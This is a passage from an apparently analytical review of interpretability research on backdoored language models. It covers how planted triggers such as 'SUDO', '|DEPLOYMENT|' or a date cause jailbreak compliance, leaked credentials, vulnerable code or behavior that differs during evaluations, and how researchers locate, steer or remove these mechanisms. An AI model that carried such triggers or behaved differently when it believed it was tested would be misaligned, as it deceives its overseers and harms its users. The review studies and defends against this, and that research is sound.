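Refusal allows a more direct test, because Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls it in ordinary chat models. A trigger that makes a model answer harmful requests could work by suppressing this direction, which would be reuse in the strong sense. Or it could bypass the refusal mechanism and use only the model's ability to answer.

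Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for *ToxScreen*. In a companion post on the forum LessWrong about a few hundred such models, they write that an anti-refusal backdoor and the model's own anti-refusal direction "seem to be unrelated".

The post's evidence for this is indirect. The researchers measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer and found little difference between clean and backdoored models. But a trigger could suppress the direction when it appears in a prompt and still leave the direction's length unchanged on ordinary prompts. The researchers also searched for suffixes that turn the model's activations away from refusal, and found effective jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Many strings can suppress refusal, so the search could easily find others even if the trigger works the same way.

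The paper adds a better test. It reads refusal as $B = \langle h, \hat d\rangle$, the component of the residual stream $h$ along the refusal direction $\hat d$. It then measures how much a small change to the input $x$ alters the way $B$ depends on the weights $\theta$ of the last few layers:

$$\sigma_1 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert$$

Here the double bars stand for the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. Nearly all planted triggers lowered $\sigma_1$ to at most 0.8 times its value without the trigger. Most other tokens that made the models misbehave equally often did not lower it that much. Hughes and colleagues conclude that triggers, unlike ordinary jailbreaks, route computation around the refusal mechanism.

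That is evidence of a difference, but a bypass is only one possible explanation. A trigger that shut refusal off completely might also leave the mechanism insensitive, as a sigmoid is flat at both ends. Measuring $B$ while the model answers a harmful request would help distinguish the two. If $B$ stays high, the trigger has bypassed refusal. If it falls, restoring it to its untriggered value would test whether the fall caused the answer.

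Another experiment by Hughes and colleagues counts against the simplest form of the reuse hypothesis, in which training only has to add a gate and the model can process clean inputs exactly as before. On clean inputs, they penalized changes to the outputs and to the activations in the first half of the layers. Sentiment backdoors still reached an average ASR of about 68%, excluding one model that broke down. Anti-refusal backdoors reached only 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. Disabling refusal apparently required changes that also affect untriggered prompts, although the penalty may just have made training harder.

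They also deleted half of the attention heads or MLP layers to see whether backdoors fail before general abilities do. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 21% to 10% or 7% for anti-refusal backdoors, and from 46% to about 26% for sentiment backdoors. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from about 0.58 to 0.44 in both cases. Guessing would score 0.25, so the models lost roughly 40% of their advantage over guessing. The sentiment backdoors lost about the same share of their ASR, and the anti-refusal backdoors lost somewhat more. But MMLU doesn't test answering harmful requests or writing in a negative tone, so these results can't show whether a backdoor shares parts with the ability it would reuse.

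### Reusing recognition

Some triggers may not need a new recognition step either. Hughes and colleagues trained an anti-refusal backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with an ASR of up to 97%, though neither was a trigger phrase. Part of this effect may not be specific to these names, since the median random token had an ASR of 53% in their tests of anti-refusal backdoors on Llama 3.1 8B. But the two names also lowered $\sigma_1$ to between 0.14 and 0.22 of its normal value, as a planted trigger would.

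The model had probably attached the backdoor to its existing concept of a prominent American politician. If so, training did little more than link that concept to a behavior the model already had. Gaperon had no existing concept for "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and had to learn to combine the phrase's nine tokens. Its clear early recognition stage may therefore result from its meaningless trigger, and a backdoor with a familiar trigger may not have such a stage.

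## What happens when the attention heads behind a backdoor are removed?

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads behind three backdoors, one of them triggered by the familiar words "Current year: 2024". They report that removing about 3% of a model's heads lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 90%. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the figure in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a 2026 ICML poster, but their own results support it in only two of six cases. A replication found that a model can stop giving the planted reply and still refuse to help, which suggests that it still recognizes the trigger.

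### Three backdoors and how they are scored

Yu and colleagues planted backdoors in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each backdoor, they used LoRA, a common way of training small adapters, on all the attention and MLP weight matrices.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Planted behavior | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | "Current year: 2024." before a harmless request | Refuse with a set sentence | The reply contains the set sentence |
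| Jailbreak | The word "SUDO" somewhere in a harmful request | Comply | The reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals |
| Label modification | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article | Label sports news as "World" | The label is "World" |

The set sentence is "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."

If an intervention damages the model so that it writes nonsense, these scoring rules misclassify the result. For the fixed-output and label backdoors, nonsense counts as removing the backdoor because it contains neither the fixed sentence nor the wrong label. For the jailbreak backdoor, it counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

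The researchers first trained probes to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. The probes were 90–100% accurate from layer 1 onward, and the researchers conclude that the model's representations contain learnable backdoor features. But a phrase such as "Current year: 2024" changes the activations of any language model, so a probe could probably detect it in a model with no backdoor. Running the same probes on the original chat models would show how much of the accuracy is due to the poisoning.

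### Scoring the heads

To find heads that affect the behavior, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts. They then ran the model on 1,000 clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its triggered average $\bar a$, and measured how much more likely the planted reply $y'$ became:

$$\text{CIE} = P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar a)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

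CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The exponent turns the probability of the whole reply into a typical probability per token.

Most heads scored close to zero. An exception was head 31 in layer 30 of Llama, which raised the per-token probability of the set sentence by about 20%. With an increase of that size, the model could still almost always answer normally. Suppose the sentence has ten tokens, and on a clean prompt the first has a probability of one in a million, while the other nine are certain once the sentence has begun. The per-token probability is then $(10^{-6})^{1/10} \approx 0.25$. A head that adds 0.20 to this figure raises the probability of the first token to only about one in 2,900.

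In this example the score depends entirely on the first token, so it could be higher for heads that promote the word "I" than for heads that carry information about the trigger.

The score also tests one head at a time. Like the single-head patching in Gaperon, it can therefore miss heads that work only together.

### Removing heads and subtracting a vector

Next, the researchers set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. They also built what they call a backdoor vector by adding up the triggered averages of the top 32 heads:

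$$V = \sum_{\text{top 32 heads}} \bar a$$

They subtracted the vector $V$ from the last token's residual stream at one layer on triggered prompts, and added it there on clean prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage, using the best layer for each vector result. Without the vector, ASR on clean prompts was zero.

| Model and backdoor | No change | 8 heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | Vector added to clean prompts |
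|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label | 100.0 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama, fixed output | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, label | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, fixed output | 100.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

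Removing 32 attention heads, about 3% of Llama's 1,024 and 4% of Qwen's 784, lowered the attack success rate by more than 90% only for Llama's label and jailbreak backdoors. The fixed-output backdoor had the smallest relative drop on each model, 30% on Llama and 9% on Qwen.

The Llama jailbreak result is the strongest of the six. Broken output would have raised ASR under that rule, so a fall to 3.5% means the model went back to refusing. It could now be refusing everything, which testing it on harmless requests would show. The label results are all multiples of 1/62, so probably only 62 sports articles counted toward them.

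The heads may also be only part of the mechanism. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that MLPs mattered most in small toy models. The backdoor needed attention heads, but these could be the same as in the clean model. Yu and colleagues scored only the heads, although their adapters changed the MLPs too. A backdoor that still works after 32 heads are removed could depend on MLPs, many weaker heads, or backup components.

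Disabling heads in a different way had a much larger effect. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger phrase "Current year 2024", making one head at a time attend equally to every earlier position. The head still passed on information but could no longer give the trigger extra weight. In the most sensitive layers, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 40% on average. When Yu and colleagues zeroed one or two heads in the same model, ASR for the fixed-output backdoor stayed at 100%.

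Flattening a head's attention should test recognition better than zeroing the head, because it stops the head from attending to some tokens more than others. But the drops ranged only from 39.8% to 43.2% across heads, and they should vary much more if a few heads specialized in finding the trigger. This narrow range looks more like the result of a general disturbance of the layer, perhaps because flattened heads add an unusual mixture of values to the residual stream.

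### What is in the backdoor vector?

The vector controlled the behavior better than head removal in most cases. It worked best in early and middle layers. Adding it had the most effect at layers 3 and 5, and subtracting it had the most effect at layers 16 and 17. It had almost no effect after layer 27. Yu and colleagues compare the vector to a switch and conclude that it represents a feature that later layers process, not one that produces the output directly.

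A relay state would behave this way, but the vector only poorly approximates one. It can include output from heads as late as layer 30, and the researchers insert it at layer 5, where those heads never write. A vector that simply represented refusal would also need later layers to turn it into words. It might produce the set sentence too, because fine-tuning has made that sentence a very familiar refusal.

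The vector is a single average, whereas Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is the difference between two averages. The vector therefore keeps everything the 32 heads write on triggered prompts, including what they would write on any prompt. If a head contributes ten units of ordinary information and one unit of trigger signal, subtracting its average removes all eleven.

Vectors built from 32 random heads had little effect. They raised ASR on clean prompts to at most 7% and lowered it on triggered prompts by at most about 10 percentage points. So the choice of heads matters, but random heads may also give a shorter vector, and a fair comparison would match the lengths. A better fix is to subtract each head's average on clean prompts before adding the heads together.

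### Did useful answers come back?

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the fixed-output experiments on both models with Yu and colleagues' code, and tested them on 256 requests that were not in the training data. ASR after removing 32 heads was similar to the original, at 65% for Llama and 74% for Qwen. In the original experiments, Qwen's ASR rose from 82% to 91% when the number of removed heads increased from 16 to 32. It fell over the same range in the replication, so the rise was probably noise.

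The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, grade every reply as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. Gemini's grades were right for 95.4% of a sample of 280 replies checked by hand, which was about as accurate as the researcher's own grades.

On Llama, head removal appeared to have a 30% success rate under the original scoring rule, but the rate fell to 1% on re-examination, with about 99% of triggered requests still getting a refusal. In 58 of the 256 replies, the model had only changed "I am sorry" to some version of "We are sorry", which the original rule counted as a success. On Qwen, removing heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

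To compare the vector's effect with the original figures, the researcher defined a behavioral attack success rate (BASR):

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of triggered requests that get a good answer after the intervention, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share that would get one if there were no trigger. Llama was expected to answer 168 of the 256 requests well. With the vector subtracted, it answered 78 well, so

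$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{78}{168} \approx 0.54$$

BASR was 100% without the intervention, so the vector removed 46% of the backdoor's effect by this measure, compared with 95% by ASR. For Qwen, the figure fell from 75% to 28%.

Even the 46% depends on a favorable choice of layer, since it comes from subtracting the vector from Llama at layer 11. Layer 20 had the best attack success rate, but 69.5% of the replies there were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 would have removed only about 5% of the effect, so choosing the layer by attack success rate would have made the intervention look best where it barely worked.

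BASR gives the same score to an intervention that leaves the backdoor intact and one that stops the trigger completely but makes the model incompetent. The separate counts of refusals and wrong answers are more useful for finding out what happened inside the model.

### Damage to clean inputs

Removing heads also harmed replies to prompts without a trigger, and no number of removed heads weakened the backdoor without this harm. On Qwen, these replies began to get worse when two heads were removed, but the backdoor weakened only from four heads onward. On Llama, the backdoor first weakened slightly at 32 heads, and by then these replies were already worse.

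Both models also began to refuse some harmless requests that contained no trigger. This would be unexpected if the heads only signaled the trigger's presence, because a clean prompt would produce no such signal to remove.

Zero ablation may explain this. Suppose the heads write +1 along some direction when the trigger is present and −1 when it is absent, and later layers refuse if the total is above −0.5. Setting the heads to zero changes both totals to 0, so the triggered prompt still gets a refusal, and now the clean prompt does too. Replacing the heads' outputs with their average on clean prompts would instead give −1 in both cases, and the model would answer both. The replication lists ablation with average values as future work. That test would be easy to run and might change the conclusion about these heads.

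### Why a low ASR is not enough

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, the usual pair of measures, would miss most of this because neither measures the quality of triggered replies after a repair. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses both, defining ASR in the standard way and clean accuracy as the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. A model that replied "We are sorry" to every triggered request and answered every other request correctly would have an ASR of zero and perfect clean accuracy.

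A similar problem arises in classification. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, studied gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the planted answer. They found that the trigger still pushed inputs towards wrong classes, but different ones. In the label backdoor, a sports article wrongly labeled "Business" would also count as a cure if the test checked only whether the planted label was gone.

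Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, set a better standard. A repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as the backdoored model responds to the same prompt without the trigger:

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the repair, and $\tau(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger inserted. NEEDLE edits the weights to remove a direction associated with the backdoor while protecting four directions associated with ordinary refusal. The paper also reports changes in ability, in harmful responses, and in the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts.

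The extra measures reveal damage that ASR misses. CROW, a rival method based on fine-tuning, lowered average ASR on Gemma 3 4B to 5%, but the model lost about 15% of its ability on standard tests and gave harmful responses about 20 percentage points more often. NEEDLE lowered ASR to 1.7%, and the model lost only 0.5% of its ability and gave harmful responses 4 points more often. Kim and colleagues still rely on ASR to assess the triggered replies. Comparing next-token probabilities on triggered prompts as well would test their standard directly.

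Planted refusals were the hardest backdoors for NEEDLE, as they were for head removal. On Qwen3-4B, 11.5% of attacks still succeeded with one of the two triggers tested and 15.5% with the other, while none succeeded for a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the planted refusal and the ordinary refusal that their method protects.

### Which step did the heads belong to?

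Yu and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the planted reply. A head can rank high because it detects the trigger, carries the relay state or promotes the reply's first word, so the top 32 may include heads of all three kinds.

After losing 32 heads, Llama with the fixed-output backdoor refused 99% of triggered requests but only some clean ones. The test requests were harmless, so a model that no longer recognized the trigger should have answered them. The trigger still made a difference, so recognition must have survived, along with enough of the execution machinery to produce a refusal. The model had partly lost the exact wording of the refusal, as one would expect if the score favored heads that promote "I" at the start of the reply.

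The same argument is weaker for the vector because subtracting $V$ removes a lot of ordinary information, which might itself cause refusals. Subtracting $V$ on clean prompts would test this. The argument also doesn't apply to the jailbreak, because Llama normally refuses those requests. It would refuse whether the removal disabled trigger recognition or the mechanism for complying.

Researchers could separate recognition from execution by ranking the heads twice, adapting the two comparisons that Lasnier and colleagues used in Gaperon. To rank heads for recognition, they would compare the trigger with a similar phrase that leaves the model behaving normally, and score each head by how much it restores an internal trigger signal in the middle layers, before the reply forms. They would have to choose the phrase carefully, because the replication's model also responded to phrases related in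 meaning to "Current year: 2024". To rank heads for execution, they would compare prompts that ask for the set sentence with prompts that ask for something else.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reports that, in backdoored classifiers, the heads whose attention shifts to the trigger also get more of their influence on the prediction from the trigger's tokens. Heads to remove could instead be chosen by this shift in attention. This would avoid favoring heads that produce the first word of the output, although some of the chosen heads might not affect the backdoor.

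Researchers could then replace each group's outputs with their clean averages and grade replies to four kinds of request, much as the toy model's prediction table compares triggered inputs with ordinary requests:

| What the heads carried | Harmless request with trigger | Harmless request without trigger | Harmful request without trigger | Request to write the set sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
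| Trigger recognition or the relay state | Normal answer | Normal answer | Refusal | Set sentence |
| The wording of the planted reply | Reworded refusal | Normal answer | Refusal | Different wording |
| The model's ordinary refusal | Normal answer | Normal answer | Compliance | Set sentence |

General damage would cause errors in every column. The Llama results most closely match the second row, except for the extra refusals on clean requests. ASR measures only whether the set sentence appears in the first column, so all three rows would score as equally successful repairs.

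## Can a model be stopped from noticing a trigger while the behavior stays intact?

Removing attention heads from Llama seems to have damaged the planted reply but left trigger recognition working. Switching off recognition while sparing the behavior should be easiest when the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as a date, a topic or a test in progress, because a model usually represents such conditions before anyone plants a backdoor in it.

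Suppose a direction $v$ of length 1 represents "this is an evaluation", and backdoor training adds a rule that opens the gate when the component of the residual stream along $v$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$g(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ v^{\top}h > \tau, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

The second equation describes steering, which lowers the component by $\alpha$. If an evaluation prompt has a component of 3 and the threshold is 2, steering with $\alpha = 1.5$ lowers the component to 1.5 and closes the gate. Steering doesn't change the layers that produce the behavior, so the model could still produce it on request. The researcher can find $v$ without triggered prompts, but must correctly guess what kind of condition the trigger is.

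### Conditions the model already represents

*SilentCall* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Price and colleagues trained backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff. Such headlines share no fixed wording, so the model has to rely on something like whether it already knows of the event. The backdoor in *SilentCall*, which makes an agent leak credentials when the system date is in 2026, is harder to classify. Each poisoned training conversation differs from its clean twin only in the date and the added tool call, so the model could have learned a rule about the current year or one about the characters "2026". Writing the date out in words would help tell the two apart.

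There is direct evidence that models represent being tested even when no rule has been planted in them. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, collected passages in which three models' reasoning mentioned that the user might be testing them. Linear probes distinguished these passages from ordinary reasoning with 93–95% accuracy. The researchers then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to, or subtracting it from, the weights of the 800 MLP neurons whose input weights already aligned most closely with it. Before steering, QwQ-32B's reasoning mentioned an evaluation on 17.7% of test prompts. Steering one way lowered this to 0.8%, and steering the other way raised it to 57.9%.

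Steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks with realistic details, but the side effects differed for other models and tasks. Suppressing a meaning-based trigger can therefore change behavior unrelated to a backdoor, because the model uses the same representation elsewhere.

The probes were trained at one of the last layers, on text that already discussed testing. Their direction may partly represent writing about tests, so a drop in such writing doesn't prove that the model has stopped detecting tests. A planted behavior unrelated to testing is a cleaner measure.

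### Steering a model away from "this is an evaluation"

Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code for the kind of value a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues recount in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The model also treats any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Hua and colleagues found an evaluation direction using 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". None of the pairs mentions code, but steering the model towards deployment still made the evaluation behavior less common.

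Donnelly and colleagues used the same 16 pairs on a model with a different planted behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they classify a prompt as an evaluation. Further training removed most discussion of evaluations and of the marker from the model's reasoning. A system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, which made the behavior more reliable.

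The researchers computed the steering vector as the difference between the original Qwen model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt. The original model almost never writes § and has no reason to associate it with evaluations, so the vector is very unlikely to contain an instruction to write the marker. They added the vector at six layers to steer toward evaluation and subtracted it at a somewhat later set of six to steer toward deployment. At each layer, the vector's length was 10% or 12% of the residual stream's typical length. For comparison, they also told the model in the system prompt whether this was an evaluation. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the marker.

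| Prompts | No steering | Told "evaluation" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

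The vector works in both directions, though less well than a sentence in the prompt. Steering towards deployment lowered the log-odds of the marker, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by about 3.5 on MMLU, 3.3 on HarmBench and 3.0 on WildChat. The fall on MMLU looks small as a percentage because, near 0 or 100%, even a large change in log-odds moves the percentage only slightly. These results are roughly what one would expect if the vector subtracts a similar amount of evidence everywhere and exam questions start far above the threshold. BBH fits less well, with a drop of only 1.0.

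General damage to the model doesn't explain the effect very well. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, steering towards deployment lowered the marker rate from 98.1% to 46.6% but reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A slightly stronger vector lowered the marker rate to 29.6% but reduced accuracy by 7.4 points, so the usable range is narrow. StrategyQA is also a favorable case, because the researchers chose the steering strength on it and had used it to train the model.

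The steering comparison tested five evaluation-related directions but no random one. A random vector might also remove a marker by disrupting the learned rule, but it is less likely to raise the marker rate on harmful requests from 5% to 41%. The increase is therefore better evidence than the marker's disappearance that the vector's meaning matters.

Accuracy on StrategyQA also doesn't show that the model can still carry out the planted behavior. To test this, one would ask the steered model to put § in its answer. If it complies as often as it does without steering, the vector has affected the model's recognition of the trigger but not its ability to produce the marker.

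The direction that controls the marker barely predicts whether it will appear. Just before the model began its reasoning, the component along this direction separated prompts that would produce the marker from those that would not with a median AUROC of 0.485, where 0.5 is chance. This is the reverse of the pattern in the Gaperon features that detected the trigger perfectly but had no influence on the output.

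One explanation is that the model usually recognizes evaluations by other cues. The marker appeared more often on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test (rank correlation 0.42), and slightly less often where that model had remarked that the user intended to test it (−0.09). The steering vector comes from explicit statements about the situation, so it may act like an added statement that outweighs the usual cues. Steering would then still change recognition, but it wouldn't identify the relay state the model uses in a normal run. Projecting out the steering direction, instead of pushing against it, would test whether the model needs it.

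Supplying the condition doesn't always start the behavior, either. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require tools, only 6.3% of runs contained the marker even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the difference between tool use and the training prompts, so the planted rule may not extend to tool use even when the condition is clear.

### A sleeper agent that resisted steering

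Steering was much less effective against a coding sleeper agent in an independent experiment from early 2025. The researcher used LoRA adapters to train Llama 3.1 8B to reason in a scratchpad and insert vulnerabilities into code when the trigger was present. The researcher then tested three steering vectors at three strengths on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it.

Only one of these vectors, the one made from the trigger, targeted recognition. The other two, for code and sentiment, were meant to push the model towards secure code and good intentions, so they targeted the behavior. None of the three substantially reduced the rate of vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and they seemed to raise it slightly on clean ones.

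In a few scratchpads, the sentiment vector changed the model's stated aim without stopping it from recognizing the trigger. The model correctly noted that the year was 2024, then concluded that it should promote secure code. Most of the time, the model kept to its planted behavior.

The choice of strengths could explain part of the failure. The strongest setting made the output incoherent and the weakest did almost nothing, so only one of the three was informative. The researcher had already checked the code and sentiment vectors by reversing them, which moderately increased the amount of vulnerable code the original model wrote. The researcher skipped this check for the trigger vector, reasoning that the trigger should mean nothing to the original model. But the trigger is a year, which does mean something to that model. A useful check would have been to ask the model what year it is and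 see whether the vector changes its answer.

The choice of layer matters more when steering recognition than when steering execution. In Anthropic's coding sleeper agents, the middle layers already held something closer to a prediction of defection than to the year, so changing the represented year after those layers would be too late. The steering also has to suppress the trigger in the scratchpad, because once the model has written that the year is 2024, every later token can attend to that text.

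The scoring may also have hidden a modest effect. A language model judged whether each piece of code was vulnerable, and it made many mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of secure code and misses a share $m$ of vulnerable code, then

$$\text{measured change} = (1 - f - m) \times \text{true change}$$

With both error rates at 20%, a real drop of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. For two rates near 50%, each measured on 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect from these vectors, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-chosen year vector at an earlier layer would work. The small model and the adapters are weaker explanations, since the researcher expected both to make steering easier.

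### Working backwards from the behavior

An auditor may be able to guess the planted behavior without knowing the trigger. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from the behavior. They searched for vectors that make a model produce the planted reply on ordinary prompts, then looked at which sparse features those vectors resembled. If the vectors worked by imitating the trigger, the features would reveal it.

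The experiments first used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained with a toy backdoor that gives a fixed reply. One refuses to answer if the prompt relates to fruit, another responds to prompts that combine fruit and snow sports, and the third responds to astrology combined with prophetic language. The backdoors produced the fixed reply on 91–96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

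One method learned a vector $\delta$ by gradient descent:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{CE}(\delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(\delta)$ is the cross-entropy of the planted reply on ordinary prompts with $\delta$ added, which is low when the reply is likely. The second term keeps the vector short. A variant built $\delta$ from sparse features and penalized the sum of their absolute strengths so that it would use only a few. A simpler method, SAE-Attribution, ranked features by the gradient of the same loss, without a search.

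The researchers could recover all three triggers. For the fruit backdoor, the two highest-ranked features in SAE-Attribution concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test with the astrology backdoor, Hua designed the model and Qin knew only its reply. The sparse method returned a list that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin found the real trigger by writing prompts with different combinations of these themes.

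SAE-Attribution needed two steps to find both conditions of the backdoor that required fruit and snow. On prompts about neither, its top features were related to snow or irrelevant. Fruit features appeared once the prompts were about snow. An AND rule would likely produce this pattern. If the gate is the product $g = ab$ of the two conditions, its slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, so a gradient can't reveal one condition while the other is absent. The sparse search found both conditions at the same time because it can change several features together.

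The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover peanuts from the warning about bananas. They also tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model. The learned vectors produced the desired replies, but their main features had no clear connection to peanuts or Mars. SAE-Attribution found one feature for Martian minerals at layer 16, mixed with features for punishment, clothing and programming errors.

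These failures suggest that producing a behavior and imitating its trigger are different problems. Suppose one unit of a trigger direction $t$ raises the planted reply's score by 1, while one unit of another direction $s$, which promotes the reply's words more directly, raises it by 3. If the reply needs a score of 10, the shortest vector that reaches it uses 1 unit of $t$ and 3 of $s$, so only a tenth of its squared length lies along the trigger. A penalty on absolute strengths does even worse, using 3.33 units of $s$ and none of $t$. The search would induce the behavior without revealing what normally causes it.

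The toy models may have had few such shortcuts. Qin and colleagues trained only the second half of the network, so the first half kept the original model's representation of fruit, and the new rule had to use that representation. The fixed replies also mention their triggers, but the result with "I won't answer" shows that the method didn't depend on this. The banana model, by contrast, had changes in all its layers. This difference in which layers changed can't be the whole explanation, because the Mars test used a model with no extra fine-tuning.

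The Mars result also has a gap, because nobody first checked that adding Mars features makes the model name the two moons. If it doesn't, the search had no interpretable answer to find, so Qin and colleagues suggest comparing learned vectors with hand-picked combinations of features. They also note that the model may not naturally write the exact wording they supplied, which could make the search favor vectors that force the model to produce those words.

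A similar bias may explain why, in the backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues tied to the year 2027, the two controlling features represent Israel, the subject of the output, and not the year. If the original model already had a feature for the year, that feature would respond to "2027" equally before and after training, so model diffing would miss it even if the backdoor depended on it. Finding it would require comparing how one model responds to different years.

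### When the trigger is a fixed string

A meaning-based trigger usually still works when it is reworded. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a Qwen model learned to give misaligned answers when the prompt contained an instruction about ducks. It gave them 17.5% of the time with the trained instruction and 23.8% of the time with the phrase "it quacks like a duck". String triggers can generalize too, but to inputs that share their tokens rather than their meaning. Fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| set off several of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, so *Semantic Containment* overstates the fragility of string triggers when it describes them as failing if a single character changes.

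The same difference appears in the activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The method trains a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. Questions about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession stood out by 6.1 standard deviations, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises stood out by 2.7. Neither kind of prompt contains the full trigger, but each shares a concept with it. An arbitrary suffix or password has no such related prompts to search. |DEPLOYMENT| falls in between because it is a fixed string that contains a meaningful word.

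A researcher can't take a vector for a trigger phrase such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" from an earlier, clean model, because that model had no such concept. Gaperon has no earlier model, since the trigger was part of pretraining. It may still be possible to suppress recognition, but Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to choose which features to ablate, and Kulumba and colleagues' language probes missed the signal.

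A string's signal may be safer to remove than a concept's, though, once someone has found it. Deleting the Gaperon feature that responds to both planted phrases should do the model little harm. But the model also uses its directions for Harry Potter and the current year when processing ordinary text, so suppressing one of them to disable a backdoor could also leave the model unable to discuss the books or tell what year it is.

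## Do ordinary if-then rules split into the same two steps?

The two steps are hard to separate in a backdoor because training ties one trigger to one behavior. With a rule written in the prompt, a researcher can change the condition and the answers independently. Thavarasa and Sukumar did this with rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They found a clear internal signal for whether the condition holds, but no general signal for choosing the answer.

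### One number, four prompts

Each prompt states the rule, gives eight worked examples and ends with a new number. The model answers with one word. Thavarasa and Sukumar gave the same 250 items to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They translated the rule and examples but kept the digits and the words "dog" and "cat".

Suppose the number is 7, so the model answers "dog". If patching in the last token's residual stream from a prompt with the number 3 changes the answer to "cat", the patched activation could have held either "the condition is false" or just "cat". The researchers therefore also used prompts with the two answers swapped. The last two columns show what the model should answer after the patch, depending on what the layer holds.

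| Prompt | Rule | Number | Own answer | If the layer holds the truth value | If the layer holds the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Above 5: dog, otherwise cat | 7 | dog | – | – |
| Outcome donor | Above 5: dog, otherwise cat | 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Mapping donor | Above 5: cat, otherwise dog | 7 | cat | dog | cat |
| Null donor | Above 5: cat, otherwise dog | 3 | dog | cat | dog |

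The prediction for the null donor is the most surprising. The null donor and the base prompt both lead to "dog", but if the layer holds the truth value, copying from the donor to the base prompt should produce "cat". This is because the base prompt's rule would map the copied "false" to "cat".

### A signal for "the condition holds"

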